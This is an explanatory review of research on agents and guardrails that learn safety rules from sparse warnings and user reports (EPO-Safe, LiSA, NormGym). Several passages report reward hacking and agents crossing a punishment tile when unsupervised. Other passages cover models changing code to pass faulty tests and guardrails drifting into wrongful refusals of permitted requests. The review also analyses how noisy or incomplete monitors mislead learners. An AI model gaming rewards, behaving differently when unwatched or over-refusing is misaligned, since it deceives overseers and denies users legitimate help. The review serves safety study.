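2. A simulator carries out the plans and records the visible reward and the number of any step that drew a flag.
3. The model reads these records. The prompt asks which actions came before the warnings, what the runs without warnings did differently, and what kinds of action might be dangerous.
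4. The model writes a new list, which replaces the old one.

In the box task, the model soon wrote that "entering from the north is dangerous; entering from the west is safe". This is correct on that grid. Gallego takes it as evidence that the agent behaves safely for the right reasons, but the flags don't show why the push is forbidden. "Never push a box from the north", "never push a box into a corner" and "never do anything irreversible" all forbid the same push here, and because the map never changes, all three stay in the version space. On a map with the corner to the east, an agent following the written rule would consider the harmful push safe and might avoid a harmless one.

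*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, describes this as a general risk. A lesson that is sound where the agent learned it can become unsafe when the agent applies it more widely.

### Results on ten tasks

Gallego used five gridworlds that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, and five text scenarios that recast the same problems as office work, such as migrating a database. Each experiment had three rounds, with three runs per round in the gridworlds and five in the text scenarios. Gallego repeated each experiment three times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three times with Gemini 3 Flash.

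A round-by-round record of one repetition with Claude shows how quickly the warnings stopped.

| Gridworld | Forbidden act | Warnings in round 1 | Warnings in rounds 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects | Pushing the box into a corner | 2 | 0 |
| Off Switch | Pressing a button that disables an interruption | 3 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | Crossing a punishment tile | 3 | 0 |
| Boat Race | Going round the track anticlockwise | 0 | 0 |
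| Whisky & Gold | Picking up an item that makes later moves random | 3 | 0 |

The first-round numbers are low partly because the agent had only three runs. In three of the tasks it drew a warning on every run, and it could not improve during the round because it reflects only afterward. Reflecting after each run might have reduced three violations to one.

This matters more in the text scenarios. Gallego doesn't report how many warnings EPO-Safe drew in the first round of these, but a comparison agent called Static provides an estimate, because it keeps EPO-Safe's starting instruction throughout. Static typically drew five warnings per round in each of three scenarios and 15 in a document review. In a scenario about support tickets it drew 50, because it closed all ten tickets improperly in all five runs. EPO-Safe therefore probably committed about 80 violations across the five scenarios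 before it first reflected. Running each scenario once instead of five times would have revealed the same problems with about 16 violations.

By the third round, EPO-Safe received no warnings in any text scenario with either model. In the gridworlds, the median number of warnings in the final round was zero on every task, but in one of Claude's three repetitions of the box task, the agent still pushed the box into the corner in every final run. One of Gemini's repetitions of Boat Race ended with 26 warnings.

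### A violation without a warning

Absent Supervisor has a short route across a punishment tile and a longer, safe one. In half the runs a supervisor is present, and the agent loses 30 points of visible reward for crossing the tile. In the other half, crossing doesn't reduce the visible reward, but the hidden score still drops by 30. The safe route scores 41, and the short route has a hidden score of 17.

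Gallego's text reports a hidden score of 41 for EPO-Safe on this task with both models. This is correct for Gemini, but the results table lists a median of 25 for Claude, with a range from 17 to 41. The 41 matches the single repetition in the round-by-round record.

Claude's median of zero warnings is misleading too. On this task, the simulator raises a flag only when the hidden score for a step is lower than the visible reward, so it never flags a crossing under supervision. The published medians and ranges fit only one combination of results. In one repetition, all three final runs took the safe route. In another, all three crossed the tile, one of them unsupervised. In the last, two of the three crossed it, both under supervision. In total, the agent crossed the tile in five of its nine final runs and drew one warning. The agent could see that it lost 30 points on each of the other four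 crossings, but a count of warnings leaves them out.

### One warning for a whole run

Gallego also tried giving feedback only on the whole run. He describes it as a single bit, but the prompt included the number of warnings. This makes little difference in the box task, because a run normally has at most one violation. In Boat Race, which lasts 20 steps, the count also shows how often the agent went wrong.

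The published comparison covers three of the gridworlds. The agent ended up avoiding violations in all three, as it had with step-by-step flags, although Off Switch took one round longer. In Boat Race, the agent began with the correct clockwise route, reversed direction in the second round, received 45 warnings, and then returned to the clockwise route.

EPO-Safe faces a far smaller credit-assignment problem than TraCeS, which sometimes failed with one label per run. EPO-Safe's plans are short, and in most of the gridworlds they pass only one or two marked objects that could have caused a warning.

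### False alarms

To simulate an unreliable monitor, Gallego flagged harmless steps in the gridworlds with a fixed probability. The prompt told the model that warnings might occasionally be noisy. When half of all harmless steps drew false alarms, the average score fell by 15% relative to a run with reliable flags. The loss came from the box task, where the score fell by 19%, and Absent Supervisor, where it fell by 59%.

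These percentages understate the harm. The box task's score fell to 35, which is what an agent gets by pushing the box into the corner every time. Absent Supervisor's score fell to 17, which is what an agent gets by always crossing the tile. In both tasks, the agent ended up no safer than if it had learned nothing. However, Absent Supervisor's 59% drop is measured from a score of 41, and Claude's median with reliable flags was only 25. Even without false alarms, one of the three Absent Supervisor repetitions ended at 17, and one in the box task ended at 35, so some of the apparent effect of noise could be chance.

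A false-alarm rate of 5% lowered the average score more than a rate of 50%. At 5%, the agent in Boat Race turned round, and its hidden score fell from 20 to −10. That drop alone would lower the average across the five tasks by 30%, even if the other four kept their full scores. Gallego suggests that a few false alarms can mislead the model without being frequent enough for it to recognise them as noise. Chance is another possible explanation, since the agent also turned round in Boat Race when the feedback was accurate. The agent is prompted to revise its rules after every round, even if nothing has gone wrong, so it has repeated chances to make a good plan worse.

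At higher rates, the model sometimes dealt with noise by using a rule that treated an act as dangerous only if it drew warnings in the same place in at least two runs. The table shows how often different versions of this rule would mark a harmless step as dangerous when the agent takes that step in all three runs of a round.

| False-alarm rate | Condemn after one warning | After two | After three |
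|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 49% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |

Waiting for two warnings works well at a 5% false-alarm rate, but at 50% it labels half of the harmless steps dangerous. Waiting for three is better. In this experiment, it would never label a dangerous step safe once the agent had taken it three times, because the monitor flags every such step outside Absent Supervisor. If the monitor missed half of all violations, a dangerous step would draw three warnings in a row only one time in eight. Gallego didn't vary the rate of missed warnings, but expects them to do more harm than false alarms, because the lack of a warning would no longer show that an act is safe. The same problem arises with slot machines that cause damage only some of the time.

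More runs would also help if the agent kept track of them. At a 50% false-alarm rate, a harmless step has a 0.2% chance of drawing a warning in all nine runs of an experiment. But EPO-Safe discards its records after each round, so the model has to start counting again unless it writes a tally into its list of rules.

### Does reflecting on reward alone make an agent less safe?

Gallego's boldest claim is that an agent that reflects only on its reward becomes less safe. The evidence comes from a comparison agent called Reward-Only, which goes through the same loop without the warnings. But its prompt included the message "No safety warnings" for every run, even runs with violations, instead of just leaving the warnings out. The model was still asked which runs had triggered warnings.

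The report of no warnings was falsely reassuring, because it gave an agent that had taken the shortcut good reason to take it again. A fairer comparison would leave out both this report and the questions about warnings.

Other experiments suggest that feedback of this kind is harmful by itself. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) gave models the same feedback every time, either that their answers were right or that they were wrong. This lowered performance by an average of 7.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 2.6% on a set of science questions. *COBALT* (2026) found that recent models were still sensitive to incorrect feedback when writing code, and often changed their programs to satisfy faulty tests.

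Even with the false reassurance, Reward-Only was usually at least as safe as Static, which never reflected. The table compares their median hidden scores in the final round, with differences of up to three points labeled "about the same".

| Model | Reward-Only clearly better | About the same | Reward-Only clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4 tasks | 5 tasks | Boat Race |
| Gemini | 4 tasks | 5 tasks | Boat Race |

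It did better where a violation also lowered the visible reward. In Whisky & Gold, for example, picking up the item usually stops the agent from reaching the goal, so the agent can learn to avoid the item without warnings.

Boat Race is a poor example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Over the three rounds, Claude abandoned a plan that scored higher on both visible reward and the hidden score, and its visible reward fell from 10 to −5. Ticket handling is a clearer example, because improper closures earn more visible reward. But Static closed every ticket improperly without reflecting, and with Claude, Reward-Only closed tickets improperly less often than Static.

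The weaker claim that reward alone often fails to reveal a hidden rule has better support. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward in some of the same gridworlds, without any reassurance about safety. In Absent Supervisor, the agents settled on the shortcut. Hidden scores rose during training, from about −63 to 25 for the largest model, but visible scores rose further, to about 40. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. The agents didn't discover the safe route, so training had no examples of it to reinforce.

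*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) offers evidence closer to Gallego's claim. It studies agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable skills. If an agent completes a task unsafely, it may save the unsafe procedure along with the useful part and repeat it later in a harmless task. All 21 combinations of agents and methods saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm with them in a new session. Learning from experience can therefore make an agent less safe, but here it did so because the agents saved whatever had worked. Checking skills both when the agent saved them and when it retrieved them cut the rate of harm from 21.3% to 4.0%.

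### Prior knowledge in place of violations

EPO-Safe learned from a handful of runs, while TraCeS needed thousands. Gallego attributes the difference to the language model's prior knowledge of the world, which narrows the set of candidate rules before the first warning.

Suppose the cleaning robot touches 20 objects in one afternoon and hears "no" at the end. Exactly one object is off-limits. On each later afternoon the robot leaves out one object, a different one each time, until the owner stays silent. If it has no idea which object is to blame, it will commit 9.5 further violations on average. If it knows enough about people to suspect the earring, and such suspicions are right 90% of the time, the average falls to one. The robot gets this knowledge from what people have written about how much they value jewellery, rather than from vacuuming up earrings.

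There is even less to work out in the gridworlds. The box task has one movable object, and Off Switch has a button and an interruption tile. A model that assumes danger comes from marked objects needs little more than one flag to identify the source. A learner that treated each combination of square and direction as a separate possibility would have to rule out many more.

The designer supplied some of this knowledge. Gallego found that the agent needed a full description of how each gridworld worked, but not of what was dangerous. With a minimal description, it couldn't find another route, and the warnings didn't help.

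The models may also have read about these tasks, which have been public since 2017. Gallego points out that agents without warnings failed and that the results hold for two families of models. The failures show that prior knowledge wasn't enough on its own, but not how many warnings an agent without that knowledge would need. The similar results across families are weak evidence against an effect of prior knowledge, because both families could have learned from the same public sources.

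Çağatan and Zhao tried to limit recall by giving models only the grid, their own symbol and the available moves. All four large models they tested this way still preferred the shortcut in Absent Supervisor. Exposure to the tasks therefore doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, but it could still help a model interpret a warning. Making the rules arbitrary, as the NormGym experiments do, excludes this help.

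### When prior knowledge misleads

If the owner's forbidden object is an old doorstop that the robot would suspect last, the robot will commit 19 further violations, twice as many as if it guessed at random. If the robot considers only valuables, it may never find the rule.

False alarms make a wrong belief harder to correct. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that touching the doorstop is harmless. If half of all harmless acts trigger false alarms, the robot needs seven flags in a row before it should think the act is more likely forbidden than permitted, compared with two flags if the false-alarm rate is 5%.

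Some guesses helped the models in Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, such as correctly reading the letter L as lava. But one model mistook the letter I, which marks the interruption tile in their version of Off Switch, for an object to collect. It walked straight onto the tile and earned a high hidden score, because a safe agent does not avoid interruption. When the tile shut it down, the model concluded that it had picked the object up. Rules based on this experience could have given a false reason for the right behaviour, and would have failed wherever the reason affected what to do.

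An explicit statement isn't always enough to displace a prior belief. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested models on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which written rules change what objects do, such as making lava safe. In 45 scenarios, they compared the probabilities a model gave to a move that followed the stated rule and to one that fitted ordinary expectations. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 favoured the ordinary move by 18 percentage points, a stronger bias than the 8-billion-parameter version showed. When the same rules were written as computer code, the larger model favoured the correct move by 29 points. Newer models may do better, but a one-bit warning carries far less information than an explicit rule, so it gives a model weaker evidence against its prior beliefs.

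### Checking a rule before relying on it

No independent replication of EPO-Safe appears to have come out by early December 2026, but related systems address some of its weaknesses. One weakness is that EPO-Safe can turn a single warning into a rule. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a frozen model that records what it learns in words, but a new rule doesn't influence its plans until evidence from separate runs supports it. Later counterexamples can narrow or suspend the rule. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent succeeded on 66% of a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 43% without its learned rules.

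EvoBelief learns how an environment works and was not designed for danger warnings. Its approach would filter out many isolated false alarms, but would normally need a second violation to confirm that an act is dangerous. For an act such as driving off the top of the stairs, an owner would probably prefer that the robot act on the first warning and risk being too cautious.

Better records can help without requiring further violations. *SHE* (2026) stores each safety rule with the runs that support it and pairs forbidden behaviour with similar behaviour that is allowed. A reviewer can then see whether a rule rests on one warning or many. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) tells its model to work out whether a warning was valid, overly cautious or false before storing a lesson from it. To do this, the model also needs the original request, the results of its actions and official feedback on the task, which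 is much more than one bit.

Designers can also write down the prior knowledge. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with safety rules written by experts and revises them using labels that mark whole runs as safe or unsafe. Each rule combines properties from a fixed list of 16 to 24, such as whether a command deletes files or whether a robot is near a hazard. With 20 properties, 380 rules combine one property with one exception, so nine well-chosen labels could in principle identify the right one. Across 291 recorded runs, the revised rules agreed closely with the labels. But no revision can express a reason for a run being unsafe that the listed properties don't capture. With EPO-Safe, the candidate rules are hidden in the model's weights, so nobody can check beforehand whether the true rule is among them.

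EPO-Safe also keeps only one list of rules at a time. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) instead has a language model propose several rules, gives each a probability, and chooses the experiment that best distinguishes between them. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) finds that a similar method, which writes hypotheses in a mix of words and code, best explains how people learn rules from a few examples.

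In the box task, such a learner could keep both "never push from the north" and "never push into a corner" as candidate rules, and ask for a map where a push from the north leaves the box in the open. Without a labeller, it would have to make that push itself, and would commit another violation if the first rule were correct.

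## A guardrail that learns from users' reports of its mistakes: LiSA

EPO-Safe's agent writes rules for itself. Developers can also put rules in a *guardrail*, a separate model that checks each action an agent proposes and either allows or refuses it. Suppose the owner's software assistant, which reads email and sends messages, proposes to tell the owner's sister about a hospital appointment. The guardrail allows it, but the owner wanted to keep the appointment private and reports the mistake.

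LiSA ("lifelong safety adaptation"), which Kim and colleagues presented in May 2026, improves a guardrail from users' reports of its mistakes, without retraining it. Each report contains the case and the right verdict, "allow" or "refuse". Users can therefore report wrongful refusals as well as wrongful permissions, whereas a flag reveals only violations. A stronger language model turns the reports into written rules, and the guardrail reads the relevant ones before it judges later cases.

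### How far to generalise from one report

The report about the hospital fits many rules. The rule "Don't tell my sister about hospital appointments" would prevent few future mistakes. "Don't share anything about my health" would prevent more, but it would also stop the assistant from sending a prescription to the pharmacist. *RLVF* (2024) studied this problem with 100 pieces of verbal feedback, each meant only for certain contexts, and measured whether a model followed the feedback in those contexts and ignored it elsewhere.

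LiSA creates both broad and narrow rules. At the end of each day, it prompts Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn the day's reports into at most three broad rules that leave out names and other details of particular cases. One rule from the tests allows people in confidential roles to share general or public information, such as event schedules, as long as they disclose no protected personal or proprietary data.

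For the narrow rules, LiSA takes all the cases reported so far and groups those with similar meanings. If a group contains both cases the guardrail should have allowed and cases it should have refused, LiSA looks for what separates them and writes a rule for each side. One group concerned telling others about an event a man called Ben attended. This was mostly appropriate if the event was a public lecture or an interfaith dialogue, and mostly inappropriate if the event involved a fringe group with radical beliefs.

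The same pair of rules lists a second difference as decisive: Emily "expressed concern", while Sarah "shared her growing fears". This is probably an accident of wording. LiSA can write narrow rules from only one case of each kind, and any two cases differ in many ways that don't matter.

Narrow rules can help only where similar cases need different verdicts. Suppose a group of similar cases makes up 10% of all cases, and the guardrail should refuse 30% of the group. If it has to give the whole group the same verdict, its best option is to allow the group, which is wrong in 3% of all cases. Narrow rules can correct at most that 3%.

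### A confidence bound for learned rules

A bad broad rule can cause the guardrail to make mistakes in many later cases, so LiSA holds each broad rule back until enough evidence supports it. It counts the rule's confirmations, $s$, and contradictions, $c$. The rule's accuracy, $s/(s+c)$, is not enough to judge the evidence, because with no contradictions it is perfect whether the rule has one confirmation or ten.

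LiSA instead calculates how low the rule's true reliability $\theta$ could plausibly be, where $\theta$ is the probability that the rule gives the right verdict in a case it covers. Before any evidence, it treats all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $s$ confirmations and no contradictions, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta<x\mid s)=x^{s+1}.$$

Setting this probability to 5% gives a lower bound of $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$. If there are contradictions, the bound is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+c$. The guardrail receives the rule only if the bound is at least 0.55.

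| Confirmations | Contradictions | Raw accuracy | Lower bound | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | no |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | yes |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | yes |
| 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.53 | no |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | yes |
| 170 | 2 | 99% | 0.96 | yes |

The threshold of 0.55 is stricter than it sounds because it applies to a pessimistic estimate. A rule with five confirmations and no contradictions has an average estimate of 6/7, or 86%. At a threshold of 0.9, a rule would need 28 confirmations and no contradictions. LiSA can use different thresholds for rules that permit and rules that refuse, so an operator worried about leaks could demand more evidence for permissions. Its designers left both at 0.55 and don't claim to have shown that unequal thresholds control the two kinds of mistake.

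The bound is only as reliable as the counts behind it, and these can include reports unrelated to the rule. A new rule starts with the whole day's reports as evidence. Reports with the same verdict as the rule count as confirmations, and the rest count as contradictions. Suppose the owner reports five wrongful permissions in one day, one about the hospital and four about bank details. A rule against sharing health information then starts with five confirmations and takes effect immediately, although only one report supports it.

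LiSA also adds up their counts when it merges similar rules, so if it merges three rules from the same day, it counts each of that day's reports three times. This may help explain how the rule about public information reached 170 confirmations in a simulation of at most 500 cases, most of which the guardrail probably got right.

A rule with so many confirmations is also hard to overturn. If the owner's wishes changed, the rule would need about 110 more contradictions before its bound fell below 0.55. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a related trade-off in agents that learn from trading tasks. Drawing lessons from single episodes lowered an agent's score on similar new tasks by 0.46, compared with an agent that learned nothing. Requiring two episodes reduced the loss to 0.04. But when the market started to behave differently, the agent with single-episode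 lessons gained 0.72 after two new episodes, while the agent that required two episodes per lesson lost 0.18.

### Results in a simulated deployment

LiSA was tested on three sets of cases. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ cover when it is appropriate to share personal information, and AgentHarm covers harmful tasks for agents. ConFaide+ adds ambiguous cases to a collection from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), which tests whether models can judge what information is appropriate in a given context.

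The guardrail judged 50 cases a day for ten days on each privacy set, and 60 a day for five days on AgentHarm. Each evening LiSA received the correct verdict for every case the guardrail had got wrong, and no feedback on the others. The scores come from cases that LiSA never learned from, 500 for each privacy set and 116 for AgentHarm.

The table shows macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged over the three sets after the last day, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail. For refusals, F1 combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of forbidden actions that the guardrail refused. Macro-F1 is the average of this and the F1 for permissions.

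| What the guardrail remembers | No wrong reports | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| A checklist (AGrail) | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Similar past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

LiSA also came first on all three sets with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the guardrail. ReasoningBank came closest to LiSA when all reports were correct, but it did much worse with wrong reports, because one wrong report can become a rule that affects many later decisions. In Synapse, a wrong report affects only similar cases, but Synapse also generalises less from correct reports.

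LiSA needed few reports. If a score of 0.818 means the guardrail was wrong about 18% of the time, it would have received about nine reports on the first day of a privacy test and, because it improved over time, fewer than 90 over ten days. Only the reports about actions it wrongly allowed would have been reports of violations.

When the reports were correct, removing the narrow rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the confidence gate lowered it only to 0.959. The gate mattered much more when 20% of reports were wrong. LiSA then scored 0.854 without a gate, 0.883 with a gate based on raw accuracy, and 0.917 with one based on the lower bound.

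Which model wrote the rules also made a large difference, because counting evidence can hold back a badly written rule but can't produce a better one. When Flash-Lite wrote them instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score with correct reports fell to 0.915, slightly below the 0.925 that LiSA reached with neither the narrow rules nor the gate.

### Wrong and missing reports

The test with wrong reports is less realistic than it looks. Because there are only two verdicts and only mistakes get reported, flipping the verdict in a report always gives the verdict the guardrail had already reached. It is as if the owner complained about a refusal and then said the guardrail should have refused. LiSA could have caught every wrong report by comparing it with the guardrail's own decision, but it doesn't.

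The simulation never included complaints about correct decisions, but a real owner might make them. Real feedback is also vaguer than a verdict. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) tried to improve models using people's responses to inadequate answers, such as a request to label the axis of a plot, and had mixed results.

The simulation also assumes that users report every mistake. The LiSA paper acknowledges that real reports may come late or be systematically wrong. Some mistakes are easier to notice than others. The owner will probably notice when the guardrail blocks a message they wanted to send, but may never find out that the assistant told their sister something it shouldn't have. If most reports are about wrongful refusals, the guardrail could drift towards allowing too much.

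### When users report only violations

Reports of violations alone would instead make the guardrail refuse too much. Suppose the assistant proposes 100 messages about the owner's health and the guardrail allows them all. The owner objects to only five and reports them. LiSA then writes a rule against sharing health information. The rule has five confirmations and no contradictions, so its lower bound is 0.61. If the guardrail follows this rule for the next 100 such messages, it will wrongly refuse 95.

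The bound fails here because the reported cases are not a fair sample of the cases the rule covers. No one reported the 95 harmless messages, so LiSA never counted them.

If the owner also reports wrongful refusals, LiSA can recover quickly. The first such report lowers the bound to 0.48, and the guardrail stops using the rule. LiSA may also group the new report with the earlier ones and write narrow rules to separate the private messages from the harmless ones.

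Neither correction can happen if the owner reports only violations. The rule keeps its five confirmations however many harmless messages it blocks. No group of reported cases has mixed verdicts, so LiSA writes no narrow rules, which helped most when reports were correct. New violations can strengthen existing refusal rules or add new ones, but nothing can weaken them because, as in apple tasting, the guardrail learns nothing from what it wrongly refuses.

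Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, measured a drift of this kind in a guardrail that stores attempts to misuse a model. They built up its memory in stages and tested it on harmful requests from AgentHarm and HarmBench and on similar but harmless ones.

| What the memory contains | Harmless requests refused, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, AgentHarm | Harmful requests allowed, HarmBench | Harmful requests allowed, AgentHarm |
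|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.3% | 14.3% | 52.8% | 36.2% |
| Patterns of harmful requests | 13.7% | 27.3% | 15.5% | 18.7% |
| The same, with written exceptions | 12.2% | 29.3% | 13.7% | 20.8% |
| The same, learned from harmful and harmless pairs | 3.7% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 22.3% |

When the guardrail remembered only harmful patterns, it blocked many more harmful requests, but its wrongful refusals roughly tripled on HarmBench and nearly doubled on AgentHarm. Writing exceptions made little difference until the guardrail also learned from real examples of what it should allow. Wrongful refusals then fell to slightly below their original level, although a few more harmful requests got through on AgentHarm than with harmful patterns alone.

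Pairing didn't stop the drift completely. When the guardrail kept learning while it faced a kind of attack it hadn't seen before, wrongful refusals rose in 11 of 12 tests, in one case from 5.1% to 17.0%. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail in commercial use whose mistakes on new threats are also mostly of one kind. They use harmless examples close to the boundary to keep wrongful refusals down.

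An owner who reports only violations won't supply such examples, so someone has to look for them. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) has a stronger model judge past interactions without seeing the guardrail's decisions. Reviewers examine the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, where both models may be wrong. Reported mistakes lead to an investigation but never change the rules automatically.

Reviewing even a small random sample of the assistant's refusals would help. If 5% of refusals are wrong, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. A reviewer can judge a blocked message without sending it, whereas the cleaning robot can learn that the rug is permitted only by driving onto it.

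### Rules that a program can check

Two rules in ordinary language may contradict each other in ways that show up only when the guardrail tries to apply both. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses formal rules, such as "refuse if the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation". A program can check whether any action would fall under two rules with opposite verdicts, and whether a new rule would reverse previously correct decisions. As in LiSA, a rule takes effect only after enough evidence supports it, and later contradictions can suspend it.

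VEPA achieved a higher F1 than LiSA in a comparison limited to the cases that VEPA's active rules covered. VEPA still needs a language model to translate some actions into formal terms. If that model records the sister as someone the owner has authorised to receive medical news, a rule against telling unauthorised people won't apply to her.

The check for reversed decisions would have caught the rule against sharing health information only if VEPA had a record that some of the 95 harmless messages were rightly allowed. Reports of violations don't provide such a record.

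## A newcomer learning arbitrary social rules: NormGym

LiSA's guardrail learns only from reports about its own decisions. Suppose the cleaning robot starts work in a care home where several other robots already clean. When one of them breaks a house rule, a nurse scolds it in front of the rest. The newcomer can learn from that scolding without breaking the rule, and also from everything the others do without being scolded. Such a scolding is a *sanction*, a flag that others can see and that penalizes the violator.

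*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn in this way. A newcomer to a simulated community has 200 steps to work out its one hidden rule, or *norm*. The strongest models learned many of the norms, but mainly by breaking them.

### Two hundred steps in a café

The community is six to ten agents walking around a grid laid out as a café. Their orange, green or blue shirts mark their social groups. The newcomer runs one errand after another, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. At each step it moves one square or waits. It earns 10 points for each of an errand's two goals and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the reward for a whole errand.

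Nothing physically prevents a violation. When an agent commits one, a red cross that everyone can see appears beside it for one step. Simple programs control the other agents. All but one follow the norm, and the one that ignores it gives the newcomer some violations to watch.

The newcomer is a language model that receives an image of the grid and a list of positions. At every step it writes down its best guess at the norm and a confidence level. After 200 steps, Li and colleagues freeze this guess and run six tests, three in the café and three in a new layout such as a bank or a library. They design each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. They count a test as passed, which they call *joint success*, only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation, so standing still fails.

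### Fifty arbitrary norms

The 50 norms fall into four families. Twelve *access* norms restrict where agents may go, for example by requiring everyone to leave through the left door. Eleven *procedure* norms restrict how or when an agent may act, such as a ban on moving three turns in a row. Sixteen *coordination* norms set the shape of the queue at the counter, for example by requiring it to run one step to the right and then straight back. Eleven *allocation* norms divide up something the agents share. One of them requires agents in orange shirts to leave through the left door, those in green through the bottom door and those in blue through the right door.

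EPO-Safe's agent could learn from a handful of warnings because it already knew what kinds of things tend to be dangerous. A newcomer to the café can't use such knowledge to work out which door people in green shirts use, so if it consistently gets this right, it must have learned the answer there. Some prior knowledge still helps, since the models know what queues and seats are for.

Arbitrary rules are also common in real communities. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call them "silly rules", meaning rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. They argue that such rules make a community's rule system more robust and easier for people to understand. A dress code gives members frequent, low-stakes opportunities to see whether the group still enforces its rules, while a rule against theft may come up only once a year. *Silly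 rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to groups of reinforcement learning agents.

### How often the newcomers succeeded

The table shows joint success in the café. In the last column, Li and colleagues told the model the norm.

| Norm family | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% |
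| Procedure | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| All | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than obeying it. The models could usually apply what they learned to new layouts, where Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3% of tests. Four smaller open-weight models succeeded in 0% to 3.3% of tests in the café.

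The best human attempts succeeded on 88% of norms, but this figure isn't comparable with the others. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts. Only the best one counted. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The average person could therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues included people mainly to confirm that the tasks were solvable.

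Li and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks from scratch, one for each norm, for a million steps each. Two versions of the network reached 8.0% and 12.7% joint success. Their main fault was over-caution. They waited on about 55% of steps in the café tests, and in about a fifth of these tests they only waited. Without the penalties for violations and collisions, the networks completed nearly every errand but broke the norm in most of them.

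### Learning from one's own violations

In principle, a newcomer could learn many of these norms without violating any, by watching others. Six of the access norms concern the café's three doors, and each makes one door either compulsory or forbidden. Suppose the newcomer knows this and sees someone leave through the left door without getting a red cross. The left door can't be forbidden, and neither of the others can be compulsory, which leaves three possible norms. Then someone leaves through the bottom door and gets a red cross, so either the left door is compulsory or the bottom door is forbidden. The newcomer can tell which when someone leaves through the right door, because that person will get a red cross only if the left door is compulsory.

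The models seldom learned like this. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score every written belief against the true norm. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then stopped improving before they matched the true norm, even though the models kept committing violations and so kept receiving evidence. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw someone else's, and hardly at all after it saw others comply.

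In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. From step 40 to step 96, the other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction. Every violation in NormGym draws a sanction, so any one of these moves was enough to refute the hypothesis, but the model revised it only when one of its own moves drew a red cross.

However, the experiment doesn't present all kinds of evidence equally. The paper's main text describes a persistent record of observed violations, but the prompts contain only the ten most recent steps and up to five older steps in which the newcomer itself broke the norm. The prompts also state the newcomer's own sanctions in words, while another agent's sanction appears only as a red cross in the current image. That information is lost one step later unless the model mentioned it in its reasoning or its belief.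 Records of compliant behaviour also drop out after ten steps.

Even a perfect learner would show some of the same pattern. Most permitted moves fit almost every plausible norm, so a single one should change the learner's belief very little. A newcomer mostly breaks the norm where its belief is wrong, so its own violations are unusually informative. Comparing the change in belief after each type of event therefore understates how useful compliance is in total.

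Neither point explains the 173 ignored moves. About three occurred per step, so the model kept receiving new counterexamples, and its ten-step memory held the positions from about 30 of them at any time. To find them, it had to compare the positions of agents in different shirts, which is laborious but possible. Li and colleagues present this case as representative. To measure how much of the overall gap comes from the memory, they would need to record everyone's sanctions in the same way and repeat the experiment.

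Another benchmark suggests that some models can learn from other people's behaviour when all of it stays in view. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put a model into a group chat with a hidden norm, such as friends responding to bad news with dark jokes and finding sympathy awkward, and showed it the whole conversation so far. In episodes where the model broke the norm at least once, more prior demonstrations of the norm by others went with fewer later breaches for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rank correlations were −0.33 and −0.24, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Four open-weight models showed no clear relationship.

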